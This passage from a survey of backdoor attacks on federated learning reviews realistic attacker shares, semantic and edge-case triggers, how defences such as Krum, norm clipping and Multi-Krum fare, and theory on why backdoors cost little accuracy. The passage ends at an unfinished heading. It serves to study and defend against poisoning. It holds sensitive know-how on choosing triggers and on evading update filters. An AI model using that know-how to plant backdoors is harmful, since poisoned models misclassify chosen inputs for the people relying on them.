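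Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at about 0.1% of clients for attackers who only poison data, and 0.01% for those who tamper with training or updates, as SoDa does. If 1,000 phones take part in each round, about one round in ten would include a malicious phone at 0.01%, compared with about 200 malicious phones in every round at 20%.

Their experiments also found that attacks with realistic shares of malicious clients did little damage, but they tested untargeted poisoning, so the finding may not hold for backdoors. Untargeted poisoning works against what every honest client is teaching the model. Honest clients have no house numbers in their data, so they teach the model nothing about them. The cost estimates apply to both untargeted poisoning and backdoors.

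Enrolling fake clients is much cheaper than taking over real ones. One computer can emulate many Android phones. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) found that some researchers assume attackers compromise under 1% of real clients, while others assume they add more than 10% fake ones. Gboard and Siri have protections against fake clients, but applications built on third-party software may not. Xu and colleagues allow for both fake and compromised clients, so a 20% share of malicious clients is conceivable in a poorly protected system. Fake clients would still need genuine examples of the main task to train on. Anyone can photograph road signs, but medical scans are harder to get.

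More recent work accepts somewhat larger shares of malicious clients than Shejwalkar and colleagues did. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue for testing with 1% to 10% malicious clients and letting the server choose participants at random. Many earlier experiments instead put a fixed number of attackers into every round, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues show is a strong assumption. They calculate that if the server picks ten of 100 clients per round, 71 of the 100 would have to be malicious for an attacker to be 99% sure of having at least four in a given round.

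A survey by Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reports that most studies of coordinated backdoors state how many clients are malicious but not how often those clients take part, although they can poison the model only in rounds they join. Xu and colleagues selected participants at random in their test with 100 clients. With 20% of clients malicious, however, rounds of 20 participants still averaged four attackers, and fewer than one round in a hundred would have had none.

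The available experiments, which mostly use added triggers such as patches on images or phrases in text, suggest that a backdoor is much weaker when the attacker has fewer clients. Lian and colleagues compared one attacker with four or fourteen attackers among 100 clients. The larger groups had a higher success rate in every repetition, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the task. Experiments with language models show the same pattern. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), raising the share of clients with poisoned data from 10% to 40% increased attack success from under 1% to over 60%. For one attack in *FedGraph* (2026), success under plain averaging was 13% with one compromised client, 15% with two and 73% with three.

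Some attacks can still succeed when the attacker controls only 10% of the clients. Dao and colleagues tested this share with randomly selected participants. In their benchmark, the edge-case attack, which is the most similar to the OOD backdoor, succeeded on 47% of its inputs on CIFAR-10 and 92% on handwritten characters under plain averaging. Chen and colleagues likewise found that several backdoors still worked on images and text under their more realistic conditions, but most did poorly on tabular data. Success rates also fluctuated from round to round, so a high rate in the last round could be partly luck.

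Attackers with few chances to participate can try to compensate by scaling up their updates, but the server can counter this by limiting the size of each update. In the benchmark of Dao and colleagues, when malicious clients took part in only one round and scaled up their updates, a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 succeeded 99% of the time under plain averaging and 0% of the time with a size limit. However, Chen and colleagues reviewed 14 federated-learning platforms and list a defence against poisoning for only three.

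The 20% figure is less far-fetched when the clients are institutions. In a federation of 20 hospitals, it means four dishonest members working together. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider tampering by such members unlikely, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. But *Defending the Edge* (2025) points out that many federations have fewer than 20 members, so each malicious member makes up a larger part of the average.

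*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) still follows the convention of making four out of 20 clients malicious, despite the criticism. An attacker with that share of the clients probably doesn't exist in a federation of phones, and the results of Xu and colleagues don't show whether the OOD backdoor would survive if only 1% or 0.01% of clients were malicious. In a federation of five hospitals with equal weights, however, one dishonest member would contribute 20% of the average, the same share as Xu and colleagues' four attackers, without controlling any other client.

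## How do attacks on rare but genuine inputs differ?

A rare but genuine input has a correct label, unlike an out-of-distribution (OOD) input such as a house number shown to a traffic-sign classifier. For example, a clean classifier of animals and vehicles will often label a photograph of an unusual aeroplane correctly. An attacker who wants a different label then has to override the correct one. Attacks on rare but genuine inputs are older than the OOD backdoor, and researchers disagree about which kind of input makes the better trigger.

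### Cars that the model calls birds

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) described semantic backdoors, which make a model give the answer the attacker chose on inputs that nobody has digitally altered. The trigger is a feature of the scene, such as the colour of a car. If the feature is common, other people will set off the backdoor without knowing it. An attacker who wants to control when this happens can choose a feature that nobody else has, such as a special hat.

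Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran their image experiments on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them picked at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars "bird". The experiments tested three features that some CIFAR-10 pictures already had: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) and a vertically striped wall behind the car (12). Only the attacker received these images, so no honest client could train the model on them with the right label.

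A single malicious client planted the backdoor in one round by tampering with its update so that it outweighed all the others. Attack success jumped to almost 100% while main-task accuracy stayed the same, then declined gradually as honest training continued. Poisoning data without tampering with the update failed to plant the backdoor in one round. When attackers could take part repeatedly, tampering with the updates of 1% of clients worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%.

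However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested each feature on only three held-out images, counting how often the model labeled 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them "bird". A rate near 100% shows that the backdoor still worked after small changes to those three photographs, but it is weaker evidence that the backdoor works on green cars in general.

The striped wall worked better as a trigger than green paint. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars are closer to the data honest clients hold, so honest training overwrites that backdoor sooner. They saw a similar pattern in a model that predicts the next word of Reddit posts, which the attacker trained to finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word. The backdoor faded faster when the sentence had a common opening, such as "like driving", than when it had an unusual one. Rare triggers apparently last longer because honest clients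 seldom have training data that contradicts the backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also imagined a road-sign recogniser that classifies a certain advertisement as a stop sign. An advertisement isn't a road sign, so they were describing what would be an OOD trigger seven years before Xu and colleagues tested one. The image experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues only used cars as semantic backdoor triggers, and cars have a correct label.

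### Planes, sevens and the tail of a distribution

Later work found that limiting the size of updates and adding a little noise largely stopped the 2018 attack. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded in *Attack of the Tails* with edge-case backdoors, which use genuine but very rare inputs.

One example is a plane in Southwest Airlines livery. CIFAR-10 has a class for aeroplanes but no pictures of Southwest planes, and the attacker labels such pictures "truck". Another example uses handwritten sevens from Swedish church records, which priests wrote in many different hands in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The attacker labels these sevens "1". Anyone can see that the plane is a plane, and most people would read the digits as sevens.

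The formal definition starts from $P_X$, the distribution of the main task's inputs. A set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}}$ of inputs $x$ with labels $y$ is a *p-edge-case set* if

$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}}, \qquad \text{with } p > 0 \text{ small}.$$

The edge-case condition restricts the inputs but not the labels. Southwest planes correctly labelled "airplane" would also form an edge-case set, and an honest client might well hold one. The attacker gives these images the wrong label.

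Read literally, the definition excludes very little, because there are so many possible images that any particular photograph has a tiny probability, even a typical one of a plane. It is more useful to define edge-case inputs relatively, as inputs where the probability density is much lower than it is around typical inputs.

Wang and colleagues made this comparison for the digits. They took a classifier trained on MNIST and recorded the numbers that one of its last layers produced for ordinary images. These numbers tend to form clusters, roughly one for each digit. Wang and colleagues described the clusters with a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves:

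$$\hat{p}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(\phi(x);\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k\big).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$, and $\mu_k$, $\Sigma_k$ and $\pi_k$ are the centre, spread and weight of cluster $k$. An image far from every centre gets a low density.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the layer produces a single number and that there is one Gaussian cluster, with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density at distance $d$ from the centre is then $-0.92 - d^2/2$. This is −1.4 for an ordinary seven at distance 1 and −18.9 for a church-record seven at distance 6.

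MNIST test images had much higher log densities than the church-record digits, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the church-record digits lie in the tail. The estimate shows that these digits are unusual for that classifier, but another network with different internal features might rank the images differently.

The density estimate cannot show that the sevens are rare rather than OOD, because a bell curve never reaches zero. In the simple example, a house number at distance 20 would have a log density of −200.9, so its density would be extremely low but still positive. The better reason for placing the sevens inside the main task is that "7" is one of the classifier's labels and the correct one for them.

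### Five tasks and a few malicious clients

Wang and colleagues assembled edge-case sets by hand for five tasks.

| Main task | Clients | Edge-case inputs | What the attacker teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 3,383 | Sevens from Swedish church records | "1" |
| Photographs (ImageNet, 1,000 classes) | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | A randomly chosen, unrelated class |
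| Sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) | 1,948 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
| Next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word |

The plane test was broader than the test with three cars, but still small. It used 49 photographs from an image search, expanded to 196 images by rotation.

The examples suggest that most users would never encounter such a backdoor. Its errors would affect small groups, such as people who wear a particular traditional dress or people whose handwriting is uncommon where most of the data come from. A house-number backdoor, by contrast, would affect any car that drives past houses.

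Wang and colleagues report that these attacks work if 0.5% to 1% of the clients are malicious, which is one or two clients out of 200, or 400 to 800 out of 80,000. That share is far below the 20% that Xu and colleagues used, but above the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for attackers who only poison data.

In the tests of defences, a malicious client took part in one round out of ten. With ten clients per round on CIFAR-10, one update in every hundred was malicious, about the same share as if two of 200 clients were malicious and clients were selected at random. When attackers took part less often, the backdoor took longer to establish but still appeared with enough training. Wang and colleagues started from models that already had main-task accuracy of 78% on CIFAR-10 and 88% on digits. The attack weakened when honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the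 same rare inputs.

### Which defences held

How well a defence worked depended on what the attacker could do. Some attackers could only change their training data. Others could also tamper with training and with the update, and did so to keep their models close to the global model.

Wang and colleagues tried both attacks against RFA, Multi-Krum, Krum and norm clipping. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others, and norm clipping limits the size of each update.

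| Defence | Poisoned data, CIFAR-10 | Poisoned data, tweets | Tampering, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| RFA | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| Multi-Krum | Defence held | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| Krum | Defence held | Defence held | Attack succeeded |

Norm clipping and RFA slowed data poisoning but didn't stop it. Krum helped attackers who tampered with their updates, because once it selects a malicious update, it discards the honest ones that would have diluted the attack. Krum can also discard updates from honest clients who hold rare data. Adding noise to the global model weakened the backdoor but also reduced accuracy, especially on Southwest planes.

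Krum works against poisoned data on some tasks but not others. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the edge-case attack against Krum succeeded on 33% of its inputs on CIFAR-10 and 97% on handwritten characters. On the characters, the attack succeeded slightly more often than it did against plain averaging.

Dao and colleagues also measured how long backdoors last by counting the rounds after the attack in which success stays above 50%. They conclude that edge-case backdoors generally outlast fixed patches. With plain averaging, the edge-case backdoor lasted longer on handwritten characters (198 rounds, compared with 48 for the patch) but not on CIFAR-10 (0 rounds, compared with 263). However, the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 never got above 50.5% success, so counting rounds above 50% is a poor measure of how fast the model forgot it.

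The planes and the striped walls have become standard test cases. For example, the defence study *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) includes both.

### Sunglasses, hats and masks

More recent work uses triggers that look natural but aren't necessarily rare. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) argue in *Beyond Corner Patches* that tests with artificial patches make defences look better than they are. They used an image-editing model to add ordinary objects to photographs, matching the light and shape to the scene.

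The first classifier sorted celebrity portraits into four hair colours. Eight clients held 1,000 images each. Two of them were malicious, and they added sunglasses to some of their portraits and labelled the altered images "black hair". The second classifier read German road signs, with 500 images per client. The two malicious clients put a small blue cap above stop signs and labelled them as another sign. All eight clients took part in every round, and the test images came from photographs that the attackers had not used in training.

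Herath and colleagues compared a plain attack, which trains on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, with a refined one called SABLE. SABLE keeps malicious updates close to the global model and helps the model distinguish altered images from the originals. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for two tasks, each with a different network.

| What the server does | Hair colour, plain | Hair colour, SABLE | Road signs, plain | Road signs, SABLE |
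|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77.2 | 81.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0 | 86.5 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1 | 84.5 | 63.4 | 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.3 | 59.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 62.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

Trimmed mean drops the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, and FilterFL is designed to isolate the backdoor in what the model has newly learned. Neither stopped even the plain attack. Multi-Krum cut the plain attack's success by 25 percentage points on hair colour and 33 on road signs, but SABLE recovered all of that loss.

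The recovery came with a loss of accuracy. Under Multi-Krum, SABLE left the hair-colour model with an accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only the six honest clients trained. An engineer might notice that eight-point drop. On road signs the drop was about four points.

These success rates may also include some answers that the attack didn't cause. Dark glasses could make an honestly trained model answer "black hair" more often. Herath and colleagues report the accuracy of a model trained only by honest clients, but not how often it answers "black hair" for people in sunglasses. The problem is probably smaller for stop signs, since a blue cap is unlikely to make an honestly trained model mistake the sign for a different one.

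Two attackers among eight clients is also a high proportion. In a separate hair-colour test with ten clients, the attack's success rate rose steadily as the share of malicious clients increased from 10% to 40%. At 40%, it reached 100% under plain averaging, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum.

*Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, isolated the effect of the trigger's colour. The researchers again used hair-colour classification, this time with two malicious clients out of ten. They added a mask or sunglasses, in black or white, to the faces and tried to make the model label black hair "blond" and blond hair "black". They kept everything else the same, including the original photographs. They ran the plain attack, and then SABLE against a server with a defence.

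| Trigger | Change the attacker wants | Plain: matching colour | Plain: other colour | SABLE: matching colour | SABLE: other colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black to blond | 91.7 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 71.8 |
| Mask | Blond to black | 99.9 | 91.3 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Sunglasses | Black to blond | 94.1 | 87.9 | 96.9 | 90.1 |
| Sunglasses | Blond to black | 96.6 | 93.0 | 97.7 | 94.9 |

The matching colour is white for "blond" and black for "black", and the figures are attack success rates in per cent. The matching colour had the higher success rate in all eight comparisons. The paper's summary gives the advantage as about 3% to 7%, but the gaps in its tables range from 2.8 to 14.3 percentage points. The largest gap is also the least certain, because one of the two rates being compared, 71.8%, has a standard deviation of 35 points.

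The effect is probably real, since its direction is consistent, but its cause is unclear. The model may learn the backdoor more easily when the trigger resembles the target class. Or a white mask may push even a clean model towards "blond", in which case some of the advantage doesn't come from poisoning. The tables don't include a clean reference model, which could separate these two explanations.

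If resemblance to the target class helps, it could also matter for OOD triggers. An attacker might find it easier to make the model label house numbers as "speed limit" than as "yield", because speed-limit signs also contain digits. In that case, testing a defence on a single target label would not be enough to judge it.

### Is a rare input a better trigger than an OOD input?

The dispute is partly about terminology. Wang and colleagues call their examples in-distribution, although their code repository has "OOD" in its name. Dao and colleagues describe the same kind of trigger as out-of-distribution. Herath and colleagues call artificial patches out-of-distribution and sunglasses in-distribution. If an input belongs to the main task whenever it has a right answer, then a Southwest plane and a person in sunglasses both belong to it.

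Wang and colleagues require $p > 0$ in their definition, which excludes inputs of zero probability, because they consider OOD inputs easier to detect than inputs from the tail. The work they cite for this concerns detectors that examine inputs to a finished model. Its findings may not carry over to federated training, where the server receives updates, because an easily recognised input need not produce an easily recognised update.

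Even for a finished model, the argument is weaker than it seems. Without any attack, detectors that rely on a model's confidence missed most OOD images in some of the federated models that Liao and colleagues tested. Poisoning trains a model to label house numbers as "speed limit", probably with high confidence, which would make such a detector worse.

The studies do not show that either kind of input makes an attacker's updates harder to filter out. Xu and colleagues found that two filters caught about 95% of the updates from their plain OOD attack. In Wang and colleagues' study, Multi-Krum also stopped the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could only poison data. In both studies, attackers who tampered with their updates got past the filters in most settings.

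Xu and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a model which generalises well may still classify edge-case inputs correctly, but they ran no edge-case experiment to test this. Wang and colleagues also describe edge-case inputs as ones that a model would normally get right, but their experiments show that an attacker can still implant a backdoor that targets them.

In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, the edge-case attack succeeded 47% of the time on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the model still recognising some of the inputs. But it succeeded 92% of the time on handwritten characters, which suggests that good generalisation doesn't protect dependably against the attack.

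The closest available comparison between the two kinds of trigger comes from separate studies by Dao and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. Both trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, uneven data, random selection and plain averaging. In Dao and colleagues' study, the edge-case attack reached 47% with 10% of clients malicious and poisoning only their data. In Xu and colleagues' study, the OOD attack reached 100%, but with 20% of clients malicious and using the refined attack, SoDa. The stronger attackers could account for the whole difference.

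No shared benchmark appears to compare the two kinds of attack. The one by Dao and colleagues includes an edge-case attack but no separate OOD attack. A fair test would train the same federation twice, with the same malicious clients, target class and number of poisoned images, using Southwest planes in one run and house numbers in the other. Each run would need a clean reference model. If Xu and colleagues are right, the planes should keep more of their correct labels. If rare inputs are also harder to detect during training, as Wang and colleagues' argument requires, filters should let through more of the updates trained on planes.

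## Why can the model learn the bad behaviour without losing accuracy?

Two sets of training examples conflict when they give similar inputs different labels. Suppose a malicious client labels ordinary stop signs "speed limit". Honest clients have nearly identical pictures labelled "stop", so no classifier can fit both, and either the attack fails or the model gets worse at reading stop signs. If the malicious client labels house numbers "speed limit" instead, those examples don't conflict with any honest client's data. At most, they replace the arbitrary answer that a model trained only by honest clients would give for such inputs.

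*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks with and without this conflict on CIFAR-10. In the first, the attacker relabelled ordinary images of one class as another. In the second, the attacker labelled Southwest planes "truck". Both attacks started from a half-trained global model with a main-task accuracy of 67.5%. By the end, accuracy had fallen to 65.2% under the first attack but risen to 78.4% under the second. The first attack lasted 250 rounds and the second 200, but the extra training should have raised accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by about seven points under either attack, probably because one class makes up only 1% of the test images there, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10.

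The OOD attack by Xu and colleagues barely changed main-task accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 71.12% without an attack and 71.13% with one. Excluding the malicious updates lowered accuracy more, because the malicious clients also train on genuine pictures. With 20% of clients malicious, averaging only the honest updates gave 69.45%. With 45% malicious, it gave 66.34%, compared with 70.54% when the server averaged everything.

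### How much does overlap cost?

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, turned this intuition into a theory. They consider a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1, where 0 is the target class. The attacker picks each training example with probability $\rho$, adds a fixed shift $\eta$ to its input and changes its label to 0. The shift could be a patch of brighter pixels. The learner then trains on a mixture of two distributions:

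$$\mu_{\text{mix}} = (1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,\mu_{\text{bd}}.$$

Let $p_{\text{clean}}$ and $p_{\text{bd}}$ be the densities of clean and shifted inputs, and $f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ the true probability that a clean input $x$ belongs to class 1. Since every shifted input has label 0, the best estimate of that probability from the mixture is

$$f_{\text{mix}}(x) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x)\,f_{\text{clean}}(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho\,p_{\text{bd}}(x)}.$$

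If $\rho = 0.2$ and an input certainly belongs to class 1, the model's estimated probability of class 1 depends on how dense clean and shifted inputs are around it. Where clean inputs are 100 times denser, the estimate is 99.8%, so the poison barely matters. Where shifted inputs are 100 times denser, it is 4%, and the backdoor works. Where the densities are equal, it is 80%. The model then keeps the right label but is less sure of it, so overlap between clean and shifted inputs hurts both the main task and the attack.

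A model trained on a finite dataset also makes ordinary estimation errors. Let $r_{\text{mix}}$ be the poisoned model's average error on the mixture, measured against the best estimate above. Its average errors on clean and shifted inputs then satisfy

$$r_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{r_{\text{mix}}}{1-\rho} + C\left(\frac{h}{1-\rho}\right)^{a}, \qquad r_{\text{bd}} \le \frac{r_{\text{mix}}}{\rho} + C\left(\frac{h}{\rho}\right)^{a}.$$

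The first term in each bound is the ordinary error. Clean inputs make up a share $1-\rho$ of the mixture, so their average error is at most $r_{\text{mix}}/(1-\rho)$, even if all the error falls on them. With $r_{\text{mix}} = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.2$, this term is 0.0125 for clean inputs and 0.05 for shifted ones. It usually shrinks as the dataset grows.

The second term accounts for overlap. The number $h$ is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the shift's length from its class mean, measured along the direction of the shift. If this probability differs between the two classes, $h$ is the larger value. The constants $C$ and $a$ depend on how the error is measured, with $a$ between 0 and 1. A longer shift reduces this term, as does a shift in a direction where clean inputs vary little, but more data does not.

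The bounds assume that each class becomes less dense with distance from its mean. They also require a longer shift when it points from the target class towards the other class. A companion lower bound shows that if clean inputs are common where the shifted ones land, some error remains however much data the learner has.

### Two clouds of points

Wang, Kundu and colleagues simulated the simplest case, in which the inputs are points in a plane. The target class is centred at (3, 0) and the other class at (−3, 0). Both classes are Gaussian, with a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. There are 100 training points, and $\rho$ is 0.2.

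Without poison, the best rule chooses the class by side, left or right, and misclassifies 4.2% of points because the clouds overlap. If the attacker shifts points up by 5, the poisoned points have their centres at height 5, while the clean ones have theirs at height 0. A classifier can then learn the bad behaviour and stay accurate on clean points with one extra rule that assigns everything above height 2.5 to the target class. That height is 3.5 standard deviations above the clean centres, so only about one clean point in 5,000 lies above it. The extra rule adds about 0.01 percentage points to the error on clean points and assigns nearly all the shifted points to the target class.

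With an upward shift of only 1, the halfway line is at height 0.5, and 24% of clean points lie above it. The same kind of rule would raise the error on clean points from 4% to 15%, and avoiding this increase would mean losing much of the backdoor.

A horizontal shift is worse for the attacker. Moving points left by 5 puts those from the target class around (−2, 0), in the middle of the other class, but they still have the target label.

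The simulations followed this pattern. They used a kernel smoother, which predicts a point's label by averaging the labels of nearby training points, and the researchers repeated each run 20 times. Longer shifts reduced the error on both clean and shifted points. The backdoor worked best when the shift was vertical. The error on clean points varied less with direction, but was larger when the shift pointed from the target class towards the other class.

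The bounds are loose. For an upward shift of 5, $h$ is 8%, and with $C = a = 1$ the overlap term allows an error of 0.39 on shifted points, although the simple rule above gets nearly all of them right. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying what helps or hinders a backdoor than for predicting its success rate.

### Directions in which clean data do not vary

For Gaussian data, Wang, Kundu and colleagues prove that the best direction for a shift of given length is the one with the lowest variance. They also find how long the shift must be for the attack to succeed, meaning that the poisoned model's errors on clean and shifted inputs shrink as fast as a clean model's error does. A clean model's error typically falls like a power of the number of examples $n$, while the overlap between Gaussians falls exponentially with the square of the shift's length. The squared length therefore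 has to grow in proportion to $\ln n$. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles $\ln n$ and lengthens the necessary shift by only 41%.

If clean data do not vary in some direction, any shift in that direction, however small, completely separates poisoned data from clean data. For example, if the bottom-left pixel is black in every training photograph, the attacker can make it slightly grey in the poisoned images, and $h$ is zero. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, which may explain why backdoors can use changes that people cannot see.

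This result applies in the limit of large datasets, and a real network may still miss a very faint signal. Wang, Kundu and colleagues tested a patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images. When they raised its brightness from 15 to 30 on a scale of 255, attack success rose from 87% to 99%, and accuracy on clean images rose from 90% to 93%.

The theory does not directly cover the OOD attack. The formula for $f_{\text{mix}}$ holds for any second distribution, including photographs of house numbers, so the argument that learning one region need not reduce accuracy in a separate one still applies. But the bounds measure overlap by the length of a shift, and adding a constant to an image of a stop sign does not produce a house number. The bounds also assume that one learner trains on all the data, that the attacker can change only the data, and that $\rho$ stays fixed as the dataset grows. In a federation,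 the server averages models that clients trained separately, and some attackers tamper with the training too. Extending the theory to OOD attacks on federations is plausible and fits the experiments, but nobody has derived the extension from these theorems.

### Does the model have room for an exception?

Separate regions help only if the model is flexible enough to treat them differently. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define a measure of this spare flexibility, the memorisation capacity. Start with a correct classifier $h^*$ and the class $\mathcal{H}$ of all classifiers that the learner could choose. The capacity is the largest number $k$ for which there are $k$ separate sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

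$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary data. In other words, the learner can attach arbitrary labels to $k$ irrelevant sets without making a single extra mistake on ordinary inputs.

For example, suppose a classifier takes inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ and answers "yes" when $x_1 + w x_2$ is positive. If $x_2$ is 0 in all ordinary data, the weight $w$ has no effect on the main task, so an attacker can set it freely. Changing $w$ from 0 to 10 raises the score of the input (−3, 1) from −3 to 7 and changes its answer from "no" to "yes", while every ordinary input keeps its score. More generally, if ordinary data fill only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least $d - s$.

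Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when the capacity is at least one, where the capacity counts only sets that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once. The capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, which measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way.

The capacity can also be zero, for example when the boundaries are straight and pass through the origin, and ordinary data occurs everywhere in a convex region. To relabel any point, the learner has to rotate the boundary across a wedge that contains ordinary data, which reduces accuracy. But the wedge may be very thin, and the loss therefore tiny. The definition of capacity forbids even a tiny loss, whereas a real attacker could accept losing a tenth of a percentage point. A model with zero capacity may therefore still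 be vulnerable to an attack that barely reduces its accuracy.

In this framework the attacker needs enough poisoned examples, but they can be a vanishing fraction of the training set. This assumes a learner that fits all its training data perfectly. Federated averaging does not work that way, because honest updates dilute malicious ones in every round, and the experiments with fewer attackers suggest that the attacker share matters a great deal. The theorems also concern triggers added to ordinary inputs, but the definition of capacity covers any irrelevant inputs, and images of house numbers fit it well.

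### From adversarial examples to backdoors

*Attack of the Tails*, the edge-case study by Wang and colleagues, bases one argument on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a trained model. If changing each of $m$ edge-case inputs by less than $\varepsilon$ makes a network give the attacker's label, then under certain conditions the attacker can get the same label for the unchanged inputs by altering a single layer of the network.

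The proof picks a layer with weights $W$ and looks for new weights $W'$. For every ordinary example, the new layer must produce the same output as before. For every edge-case example, it must produce the output that the old layer gave for the adversarial version. Later layers stay as they are, so the network keeps its answers on the ordinary examples and gives the attacker's label on the edge cases. These requirements form a system of linear equations, and its smallest solution satisfies

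$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{m}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's inputs, is close to zero when one example's internal representation is nearly a linear combination of the others. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $m = 100$ and $\sigma_{\min} = 0.5$, the change is at most 0.2. With $\sigma_{\min} = 0.05$, it could be as large as 2, which is more than the norm of the layer itself, since the theorem assumes that no layer has a norm above 1. A lower bound also shows that the change must be large if an ordinary input and a backdoor input have similar internal representations.

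The theorem's conditions are demanding. The network must be fully connected and use ReLUs, and the internal representations of all the examples must be linearly independent, which requires a layer with at least as many inputs as examples. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that means at least 50,000 inputs. The theorem guarantees the right answers only on the listed examples, and it doesn't show that poisoned updates would lead training to the weights it describes. On the other hand, the proof doesn't depend on the edge-case inputs being rare, so it would apply equally to house numbers that have adversarial versions.

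Both theories predict that larger models are easier to backdoor, and Wang and colleagues tested this. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with its layers at half, normal and double width, and the wider networks were easier to backdoor. They found the same trend in a tweet classifier at four sizes. Shrinking the model is an unattractive defence, though, because the smaller models were also worse at their main task.

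### When does a stronger trigger work less well?

The theory of Wang, Kundu and colleagues implies that a longer shift always helps the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion because it distinguishes the trigger's strength in training from its strength in use, which the earlier theory treats as the same. The two can differ because an attacker can edit training images freely, while the size of a sticker on a real sign is limited.

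Suppose a linear classifier assigns inputs with positive scores to the target class, and gives an ordinary input of the non-target class a score of −1. A trigger of strength $s$ adds $ws$ to the score, where $w$ is the weight the classifier learns for the trigger. If training pushes poisoned examples to a score of +1, then $w = 2/s$.

| Strength in training | Learned weight | Score in use, at strength 1 | Does the attack work? |
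|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 + 2 = +1 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | No |

If the trigger is strong during training, the classifier needs only a small weight to recognise it, and that weight is too small for the weaker trigger that appears when the model is in use. A very weak training trigger would require a large weight, such as 20 at $s = 0.1$. Training usually penalises large weights, so the classifier continues to misclassify the few poisoned examples.

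Flynn and colleagues prove a version of this for regularised linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes, in the setting where the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. With squared error, the average learned weight on the trigger is approximately

$$\frac{A s}{B + C s^{2}},$$

with positive constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ that do not depend on $s$. The weight rises at first, peaks at $s = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls towards zero. The classifier's reliance on the genuine difference between the classes meanwhile keeps rising, which also works against the attack.

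Accuracy on clean data rises with the strength of the trigger used in training, because poisoned examples that are easy to classify distort the rest of the model less. As the trigger becomes very strong and data plentiful, the classifier approaches the one that clean examples alone would have produced. The accuracy gain appears only when data are limited, because the classifier's scores then contain random noise, which a clearer signal helps to overcome.

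The proofs assume that the trigger direction is nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes. In experiments with two CIFAR-10 classes and 5% poison, a deep network showed the same rise in clean accuracy and the same peak in attack success, so the effect isn't limited to linear models.

The two theories are compatible. When the same trigger appears in training and in use, more separation helps the attacker, and in both theories directions of low variance are the most dangerous. A stronger training trigger works less well when the trigger in use is weaker. Something similar might happen with OOD inputs, although the analogy is loose because a whole image has no single "strength". For example, a model poisoned with crisp close-ups of house numbers might respond weakly to a small, blurred number across the street.

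### What honest clients do to a backdoor

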